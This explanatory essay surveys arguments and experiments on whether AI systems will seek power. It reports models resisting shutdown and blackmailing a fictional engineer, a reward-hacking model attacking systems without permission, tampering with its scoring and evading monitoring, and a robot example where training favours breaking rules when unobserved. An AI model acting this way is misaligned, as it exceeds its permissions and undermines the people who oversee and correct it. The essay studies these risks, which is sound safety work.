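The analogy works for gas because closing a door in the ordinary way doesn't sort the particles. Training does sort AI systems, by whether they succeed and by anything else developers reward or penalize. A commenter on the forum copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple solutions and so doesn't draw at random. Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to counting possible systems. Counting plans is therefore a reasonable first guess only if the sorting mostly doesn't depend on how dangerous the systems are,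 and it is a poor guess for a system that developers have also successfully selected for avoiding dangerous means.

### What the incentive depends on

If instrumental convergence depends on the agent, it helps to know which of the agent's features matter. In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that some of his earlier work had been too vague about instrumental convergence, and he set out the conditions under which an AI system would seek power as a means to another end.

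Some of the conditions concern how the system acts. It has to plan using a model of the world that represents the uses of power, as in the first of his six premises, and this planning has to drive its behaviour. A language model may be able to write a plan even though no plan drives its output. The system also has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers have to include one for seizing power.

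The system must also care, at least a little, about what happens in the world over a period long enough for it to acquire power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power would help, but the agent may not have time to break into anyone's machines to get it.

Finally, seeking power has to be the best option overall. Carlsmith compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how satisfied the agent would be without the extra power, how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it minds what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. An employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it, might still prefer her ordinary job to lying, stealing and living on the run.

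A simple task shows how much these features can change. Suppose an agent has 30 days to screen chemical compounds for a better battery material, and scores one point for each compound it screens. It can screen 100 a day on the company's computers. It could instead spend the first two days trying to break into other firms' computers. It has an 80% chance of succeeding, after which it could screen 1,000 a day. If it fails, the company shuts it down and it scores nothing.

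| The agent's situation | Expected score using company computers | Expected score from breaking in | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, every compound counts | 3,000 | 0.8 × 28 × 1,000 = 22,400 | Break in |
| Two days instead of 30 | 200 | 0 | Company computers |
| Only the first 1,000 compounds count | 1,000 | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | Company computers |
| A 10% chance of success instead of 80% | 3,000 | 0.1 × 28,000 = 2,800 | Company computers |
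| Failure costs 100,000 points | 3,000 | 22,400 − 20,000 = 2,400 | Company computers |
| A rule against breaking into computers | 3,000 | Ruled out | Company computers |

The task is the same throughout the table, and more computing power would help the agent screen compounds faster in each row, but the agent breaks in only in the first.

None of these changes is a complete safeguard. Whether a short deadline restrains the agent depends on how long the break-in takes. Here breaking in becomes the better plan once the deadline is more than about 2.3 days away, and it would take a much shorter deadline to restrain a more capable agent that could break in within an hour. A bounded goal works only while the ordinary method is reliable. If the company's machines failed so often that the agent expected to screen only 700 of the 1,000 compounds, breaking in would be the better plan.

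Following a rule means giving up some expected results, in this case 19,400 compounds, and the rule may leave similar plans open. An agent that would never break into a computer might still trick a colleague into giving it a password. Carlsmith makes this point about a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It could probably find a route that its inhibitions didn't cover, and it would have little reason to fear failure. Even a small advantage from taking over could then be enough, provided the result was better than its best alternative. He thinks the classic argument for power-seeking is most convincing in this situation, and that writers who don't assume it have to examine the agent's options and motives in much more detail.

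Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of the other conditions, because people want AI that can run a company or finish a week-long project. He is less sure that they will build agents with a long horizon, because many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the indefinite future. But someone might ask an agent to help a company grow over five years, and an agent could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if it took "harmless" to include preventing harm in the distant future. He is much less sure that seizing power would be the best option overall, even for a superintelligent agent.

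### Whether competition will produce expected utility maximizers

Every agent in the table picks the plan with the highest expected score among those it hasn't ruled out. Coherence arguments are meant to explain why advanced AI systems would choose in roughly this way, whatever their developers intended. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, so designers, competitors or the agent itself will correct this.

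The simplest case is a traveller who prefers the coast to the city, the city to the mountains and the mountains to the coast. Someone could sell this traveller a series of swaps for £1 each. After three swaps, the traveller would be back where they started and £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, connects this idea with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about agents whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. *Transitivity* means that its preferences never form a cycle like the traveller's. *Continuity* rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. *Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. If all four hold, there is a utility function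 for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Levine suggests that competition may gradually favour agents that behave like this, since the others lose money to anyone who notices that they don't. But he considers the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that maximizing expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. A creature that twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If he is right, we can't tell whether an AI system will seek resources just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

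Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. The relevant test is whether a system's actions fit its actual preferences. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. An observer could invent a strange utility function under which these choices make sense, but if the assistant just wants a good membership at a low price, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. A rival assistant that doesn't waste money also has an advantage over it.

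Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's aims much the same but help it pursue them with less waste. For example, an assistant that wanted cheap gym membership is unlikely to end up wanting to twitch. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also argues that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee that advanced systems will reach it.

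Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems as showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to sure losses. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how an agent would behave when offered a series of trades.

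Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. This person isn't indifferent, because if they were, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer. It can still avoid money pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it could pass up the egg and the dollar to get the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar worse off. The policy rules out that swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, so the agent keeps the album. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and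 it can foresee the trades.

This matters for power-seeking because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent with a gap between stopping today and stopping tomorrow doesn't have to give up anything to choose between them. Tarsney's results on survival don't cover such an agent, because they assume a utility function that ranks every pair of outcomes.

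In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic compared Thornley to someone who says that the impossibility theorems about voting aren't real theorems. Thornley replied that he was using "coherence theorem" in the sense earlier writers had given it. If an agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, the Complete Class Theorem does connect maximizing expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, which do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none. Thornley's more important objection is that nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

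Other critics doubt that avoiding every possible money pump is worth the effort. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director is consistent. Someone who wants to cheat an agent also has easier methods than a money pump, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency takes computing power and effort that could improve the agent in other ways. An agent with cyclic preferences might even object to building a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the successor has to drop one of these preferences. If it drops the preference for C over A, it might pay to swap C for A, which the original agent would count as a loss. On this view, which is close to Grace's conclusion, AI systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility as they improve, especially where someone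 is likely to exploit them, but they may never come very close.

Even if the coherence argument succeeded completely, most of the table would stay the same. An agent with a two-day horizon, a bounded goal or a strong dislike of failure can be a perfect expected utility maximizer and still use the company's computers. Coherence makes an agent pursue its aims consistently, but the danger also depends on what those aims are and how far into the future they extend.

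Tests of how coherent current language models are have given mixed results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported coherent preferences when researchers forced models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and greater coherence in larger models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) cast doubt on whether models have coherent values. It used 100 "ladders" of statements, on which a model with such values should favour each step more often than the one below. The smallest model tested did better with reasoning switched on than two larger ones did with it off. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices were highly transitive but shifted with economically irrelevant details. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that most choices between moral principles fitted a single ranking, although no model was transitive in all 12 sets of stories.

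*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is the most relevant of these tests for predicting power-seeking. A single ranking of outcomes predicted about 94% of seven models' choices between new pairs, so their stated preferences were very consistent. But those preferences did not work as incentives in the behavioural experiments that followed. Under Carlsmith's conditions, such a ranking would give a model a reason to seek power only if it also guided the model's actions.

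## The view that training produces it

A language model's goals come from training rather than being written in by hand. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards some attempts more than others. Either stage could lead the model to seek power. Reinforcement learning could strengthen power-seeking if it helped the model complete tasks, and pretraining could lead the model to copy power-seeking from the people and characters in the text.

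If reward causes power-seeking, more training on outcomes should increase it, at least where power helps to bring those outcomes about. If the behaviour comes from imitation instead, changing the training texts should change it even when the rewards stay the same.

### How reward could strengthen power-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation in the network came before a success. Suppose a company trains an agent on thousands of long tasks, such as running experiments or building websites. On some attempts the agent happens to reserve extra computers, and those attempts finish on time more often. Training then makes the agent more likely to reserve extra computers. Training can teach an agent to seek power in this way even if the company never rewards power itself, as long as agents with more power do better on the tasks it sets.

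Turner distinguishes instrumental power-seeking, in which an agent acquires computers because they will help with its task, from intrinsic power-seeking, in which it has learned to want them for their own sake. He thinks training is likely to produce the intrinsic kind.

The scores might not prevent this. Suppose extra computers help on 600 of 1,000 training tasks and make no difference on the other 400. An agent that reserves them only when they help will succeed on the same tasks as one that always reserves them, so rewarding success can't favour either. Penalising needless reservations would favour the first, but the developers would have to think of doing so. Turner adds that checking the agent's actions as well as its results may not help, because both motives can lead to the same actions. He would like to find ways to give feedback on the model's internal activity instead.

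In the intrinsic case, the agent wants power for its own sake, rather than as an instrumental goal. It came to want power because power was useful during training, but it may go on wanting it when it is no longer useful. A short deadline or a modest task would remove the instrumental reason to seek power, but might not change this agent's behavior. Turner imagines two examples, neither of which requires a long-term plan. In the first, an agent that cares about its user buys a little more computing time than it needs and moves some of the user's money into its own account, "just in case". In the second, which is more dangerous, the agent copies itself to another machine in case something happens to the original.

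Turner compares this to flattery. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so training on their ratings can teach a model to flatter them, although nobody intended this. He predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. He also expects them to take power in unfamiliar settings in ways that don't seem to serve any larger plan.

Carlsmith's point that a system might cooperate until power-seeking became less risky also applies during training. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with misaligned goals might behave well because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the reward for behaving well would strengthen those goals. This explains how such goals could survive training, but only if the system already has them and knows that people are watching.

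### Goals that fit the training but go wrong later

Training can also instil the wrong goal, as with the program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted everything the agent did in training.

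Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what such an agent would do about shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these at random and then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or go to places it never saw in training.

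Suppose the agent can reach one of these places on its third step and return to it every second step after that. If each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by a tenth, all these visits together are worth about 4.3 immediate ones. Shutdown happens only once, so it counts as one visit. If a goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and the new place a reward of 1, shutting down is worth 5 and going to the new place is worth about 4.3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and going to the new place is worth about 21, so the agent avoids shutdown. Training could not distinguish these two goals, because the agent encountered neither shutdown nor the new place during it.

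Every place the agent can keep returning to allows another swap of this kind. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if there are n such places and the agent is patient enough, at least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals will lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine places, that is at least 90%. Patience matters because the swap might not change an impatient agent's choice. If each step of delay halved the value of a reward, the visits in the example would together be worth only a third of an immediate reward.

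The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all. One critic of Turner's earlier theorems suggested that neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan, in which case they could earn high rewards without acquiring the usual instrumental goals. The proof also treats all compatible goals as equally likely, so Thorstad's objection to counting goals applies too. As *The Veto Variable* points out, Krakovna and Kramar replace the assumption that agents are optimal with an assumption about which goals they learn, and they offer no experiment to support it.

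Their result also covers only agents that never encountered shutdown in training. If developers trained the agent to accept shutdown, some of the swaps would change what it did in training, and the proof would no longer apply. Such an agent might still have learned to accept shutdown only in familiar settings, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach the coin only where it usually lay. Good behaviour in training therefore rules out fewer goals than it seems to, but we can't use the theorem to work out which of the remaining goals a real system is likely to have.

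### What more training on outcomes has done so far

The simplest form of the reward explanation predicts that models will show more instrumental behaviour the longer developers train them on outcomes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, a family of open models with public copies saved at many points in training. The last stage of that training rewards answers that a computer can check, mostly in areas such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave each copy the same 76 scenarios, which covered evading shutdown, deception and similar behaviour, and had another model judge the replies.

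In the smaller OLMo-3 model, 25% of replies contained instrumental reasoning before preference training, and 38% did after it. The share reached 46% early in the next and final training stage, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model, it fell from 36% before preference training to 22% at the end of the final stage.

This counts against the simple prediction, though the measurements are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. The experiment also cut off replies at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which could hide the decision of a model that had learned to reason at length. More importantly, Turner's argument is about tasks on which power helps, and Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that solving a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

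Training on outcomes can still change what a model is trying to do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents claiming that the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewarded one style of code while OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second version on documents claiming the reverse. Copies saved later in training tended to write more of their code in the style the grader supposedly rewarded. Late copies were also much more likely than early ones to be honest or dishonest depending on which they believed the grader rewarded.

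A model that pursues reward strongly enough may take power to get it, even if power isn't its goal. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In simulated security tests, the model later attacked systems it had no permission to touch in order to find the answers. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and tried to get around monitoring. The earlier version of the model, without this training, never made an unauthorized attack.

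Even so, Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. It seemed to behave well when there was no clear grader to satisfy. It had learned from reward to use harmful means, including access to other people's computers, but apparently only for a short-term goal. An agent with only short-term goals has little reason to seek power that would become useful much later.

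Other models have generalized even less from cheating. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a varied set of coding tasks where cheating was possible. Both came to cheat often, but neither showed more sabotage, deception or other broad misalignment than before training. On a test where a model could get more processors than it was allowed, it cheated more as training went on, but mostly through a shortcut that didn't involve getting extra processors. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive, though they warn that longer or more varied training might have had a different result.

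These experiments support the first step of the reward explanation, that training strengthens behavior that earned reward. They give less support to the next step, that training also produces a lasting desire for power, but none of them trained agents on long tasks in which gathering resources repeatedly helped them earn reward.

### How a model could copy power-seeking from human writing

Models may absorb human motives from text, as Amodei says they do, because representing what a character wants helps to predict what the character will say next. Many characters want to live, get rich or keep their jobs, and some are machines that rebel. Developers later train the model to answer as an AI assistant, but their examples can't cover every situation. In situations they don't cover, the model may act the way a reader of its earlier training texts would expect an AI to act. For example, if fictional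 machines usually resist shutdown, the model may resist it too, because resistance is a likely continuation of the text.

A model trained to imitate people might seek power even if power had never helped it in training. Imitation can also pass on restraint, since people in books and conversations often hold back. Byrnes attributes much of the apparent decency of today's models to their imitation of human social behaviour.

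Anthropic came to favour this explanation for one of the best-known cases of an AI resisting shutdown. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed Claude 4's behaviour to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of conversations. In their account, when the model had to act with tools, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

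Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reward did not cause the misbehaviour, partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. But the runs they describe used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so those runs provide little evidence about what happens when developers reward only success.

### Experiments that change the texts

Researchers can test the role of imitation by training otherwise similar models on different texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary text, mostly from the web. They filtered the second model's text to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations.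 The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with many goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
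|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI systems | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI systems | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had the largest effect, but this doesn't show that bad examples caused the problem. The second row is better evidence about the cause, because harmful choices fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Choosing at random would produce 50% harmful choices, so the model trained on ordinary text didn't have a strong preference for power.

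The differences partly survived further training. All four models had the same training on conversations and preferences. When they were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI systems made harmful choices 9% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. But the model that had read about badly behaved systems now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

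Training on descriptions of a behaviour can affect what a model does even if the descriptions contain no examples to copy. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating for reward without demonstrating it. Training on these documents raised the share of test tasks on which their largest model cheated from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training instead on documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that checked the model's code, but some milder effects remained.

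Anthropic has since tried to prevent blackmail by training models on texts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a temptation similar to the ones in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

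The texts a model is trained on can also affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different statement of values, then gave both the same training on good behaviour. The models adopted different values. The effects of reward and imitation may therefore be hard to separate in practice.

### Whether training on outcomes will outweigh the texts

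One objection to the imitation explanation is that it may apply only to today's models. Developers are using more reinforcement learning, and a system that has spent most of its training pursuing outcomes may keep little of the character it picked up from books. Its motives would then depend mainly on what had earned reward.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. It repeated part of the experiment by Tice and colleagues on a more capable model, similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then underwent reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original experiment, the copies still differed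 in the expected order, but by less than before. In most tests with open-ended conversation, the good and bad documents had similar effects. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies did about equally well on average.

A member of the team that wrote the documents replied that they had spent only about three days on them, and that the good examples did help in some of the agent tests. Better documents might have a more lasting effect. But the result suggests that training documents can shape how a model answers questions about power without changing how it acts when it has tools.

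A small amount of later training can also override the effect of the texts. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about AIs that dispatch trading ships and follow a charter of fair rules rather than maximize profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

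Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's effect even without such conflicts. In a different model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the practice used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used trial and reward. In another version, where the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the profitable ship.

Defenders of the imitation explanation can reply that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, and that what the model learns from a success may depend on how it already interprets that success. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides good evidence for the second point. Jose and Stastny rewarded a model for cheating on coding problems, and it became more willing to do unrelated harm, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. When the training instructions said that cheating was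 acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider harm largely disappeared. The instructions changed what cheating meant to the model, which Jose and Stastny think already associated cheating with bad character. It most likely learned this association in pretraining.

They also tried to remove the association by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model came to speak well of cheating, but after the same reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. In a separate test, training on documents led the model to associate cheating with particular ethical views for the first time. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations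 more easily than they can override old ones.

This may help explain why Yudelson and Ivanov saw so little spread from cheating to wider misalignment. They suspect that earlier researchers encouraged the spread by first training their models on documents about reward hacking. But Jose and Stastny saw the spread without any such documents, although their instructions told the model how it could cheat. The choice of model or tasks probably matters too.

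Training on outcomes can outweigh what a model has read, as the objection says, but it doesn't necessarily lead to power-seeking. In OpenAI's experiment, the models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even without safety training, on every conversation test except the one for blackmail. Much may depend on whether the tasks reward taking power, which developers can partly control. For example, they can penalize an agent for reserving computers it doesn't need. Penalizing power-seeking will be harder for an agent that runs a company for several years, because raising money, winning influence and staying in operation are part of doing that job well.

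## The view that it comes from missing social drives

People run companies for years too, and money, influence and staying in business are as useful to them as they would be to an AI agent. Some of them cheat, and a few take everything they can, but most don't, even though they are intelligent and can plan far ahead. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute by studying the brain, expects future AI systems to be ruthless. He thinks anyone who shares this expectation has to explain why people mostly aren't.

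*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* argues that the human brain has a reward signal, Approval Reward, that makes us feel good when others approve of us, even if we only imagine their approval. It treats instrumental convergence as the default for an agent that lacks this signal. It rejects the explanation that people don't show instrumental convergence simply because they are not smart or reflective enough.

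Byrnes accepts the usual arguments that power is useful for most goals. He explains why people who could use more power tend to hold back from seeking it, and why a machine might not. His view is compatible with the rational-choice and option-counting accounts, and it depends on something like them being right, because a lack of restraint would make no difference if power were useless to the agent.

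### How Approval Reward works

Byrnes thinks of the brain as a reinforcement-learning system whose reward function comes from the genes. Eating when hungry feels good, pain feels bad, and there are dozens of other built-in rewards. One of these, Approval Reward, is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. When Byrnes talks to someone, he feels good if the other person seems pleased and bad if they seem displeased, so he comes to want that person to like him and what he is doing.

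Imagined encounters then come to trigger the signal too. Someone who is afraid of spiders gets nervous when told there is one behind them, even before seeing it. Similarly, the thought of Zoe's reaction comes to produce a weaker version of the reward from her real reaction. Byrnes (*Social drives 2*, 2025) guesses that some people check how they would look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, because each check brings a small, immediate reward. He calls that feeling pride. When someone he admires praises one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

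People care most about the approval of their friends and of those they look up to. A 13-year-old, for example, copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. Approval does not inherently favour kindness, and would reward ruthlessness among people who admire it. The desire for approval therefore restrains people from grabbing power only if those they admire would disapprove.

Byrnes had already proposed a brain mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Inborn detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings, so any feeling it represents at that moment is one it associates with the other person. The circuit turns that person's apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward or punishment, which is larger if the encounter seems important. For an enemy, it does the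 reverse, so people feel compassion towards friends and spite towards enemies. The same circuit also produces the wish to be liked, because someone who is looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you.

### Why rewarding a robot for obeying rules is different

Byrnes thinks that rewarding a robot whenever it follows the rules would not have the same effect, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules.

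Suppose a robot has 100 opportunities to break a rule and gains 1 point each time it does. Its trainer watches 90 of them and deducts 5 points for each violation seen. A robot that always obeys scores 0, and one that always breaks the rule scores 100 − 450 = −350. A robot that can tell when the trainer is watching breaks the rule only on the other 10 occasions and scores 10. Training favours this third robot, and would do so even if the trainer missed only one opportunity in 100.

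Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that setting traps for the robot would not solve the problem, because a robot that falls into a trap learns to recognize traps. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times will still leave if a riot opens the gates.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist. Approval Reward is different because it also responds to what a person is thinking. Someone who considers lying to a friend may picture the friend finding out, and feel bad before telling the lie. The feeling doesn't stop immediately even if the person is sure the friend will never know, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing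 that the spider can't get out. Byrnes allows that the effect may be small, and that people sometimes break norms when they expect to get away with it.

This argument is most convincing for an agent that gets all its motives from reward. A language model has already absorbed motives and associations from text, and Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that these affect what it learns from a reward.

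### Why people let their goals change

The contrast most relevant to instrumental convergence is in what agents want to want. Byrnes accepts that Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity applies to any agent that plans ahead and has no Approval Reward. If such an agent wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to keep wanting to, because that makes a cure more likely. Its preferences about its own goals follow from its preferences about the world.

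In people, a desire can also bring a reward or a punishment directly, because the brain's reward function responds to thoughts. For example, a 13-year-old who loves collecting stickers has the ordinary reason to keep loving them, since he will end up with fewer stickers if he stops. But the older pupils he admires would find the hobby childish. He feels embarrassed when he pictures himself as a sticker collector and proud when he pictures himself having outgrown it, so he may well want to stop wanting stickers.

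In Byrnes's view, people want to have roughly the desires that would impress those they admire, if those people could read minds. This gives people no special reason to keep the desires they already have. If the boy's idols admire people who grow and change, he will want his goals to change. Byrnes thinks the same process explains why people distinguish their "true" desires from mere urges, as when someone craves sweets and wishes they didn't.

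Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Byrnes offers a reason why people often do this willingly, and why a machine might resist even if that argument is right. But he concedes that Approval Reward can also make someone want to impress a particular person next year. This is an ordinary goal about the future, so the person has the usual reasons to preserve it and gather the means to achieve it. Approval Reward therefore weakens instrumental convergence only to the extent that people act for the pride they feel now rather than for the admiration they hope to win later.

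### Correction, long plans and other people

Byrnes draws several other contrasts between human intuitions and the behaviour he expects from AI, including one about accepting correction. When people try to help someone and the help is unwelcome, they usually try something else. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward. An agent without it would treat the objection as an obstacle to its plan, unless it had some other reason to care.

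Byrnes thinks people usually start to benefit from a long-term plan at once, even when it seems to require a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car, for example, feels proud and tells friends about the plan, or at least imagines telling them. People are so used to this that they distrust anyone who seems to be following a long, unpopular plan purely for its results. When they hear that someone has taken a highly paid job to give the money away, many assume that the person really wants the money or the status. An agent without Approval Reward would instead choose each step for its results, however strange or unpopular the step was.

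Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people want to follow norms and punish those who break them, even when doing so doesn't benefit them. Courts and police forces can then deal with the remaining 1%. He expects that no future AI systems will have this desire, in which case the systems enforcing a rule would also be looking for ways around it. If he is even roughly right, the institutions that keep power-seeking people in check would do much less to contain AI systems.

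Byrnes's last contrast is about seeing other people as a resource to exploit. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines someone without social drives watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets you ice cream, and will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps by feeling sorry for him if he looked sad. The observer may understand Ahmed's feelings well, as a hunter may understand an animal's, without caring about them. An AI system could therefore become very good at understanding people without becoming kinder to them.

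### Which AI systems would lack it

An AI system that acted at random would almost never achieve something as difficult as founding a successful company. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) sees only two ways a system could do it in practice. It might search for actions that bring about what it wants, or it might imitate what skilled people do. He expects a system that searches to be ruthless by default, but not one that imitates, because most of the people it would imitate aren't ruthless.

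Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities mainly from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* he put imitation's share at 99%, a rough judgement based partly on a made-up example. Since people have Approval Reward, a model trained to imitate them behaves to some extent as if it did too. Byrnes declines to say whether this would last in far more powerful language models, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do things like invent technologies and carry out complex projects. But he thinks later training can erode this behaviour. Training on people's ratings removes rude and incoherent answers, but can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that is nice only until it has a good opportunity not to be. Rewarding success at tasks then favours the second kind.

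Evidence from current models supports this only in part. Qi and colleagues' model learned to attack other systems for reward, but OpenAI's models improved on most conversation tests while developers rewarded them for solving problems. Byrnes also said the 99% figure might stop being true if developers scaled up reinforcement learning enough. In July 2026, he still held that language models were mostly powered by imitation.

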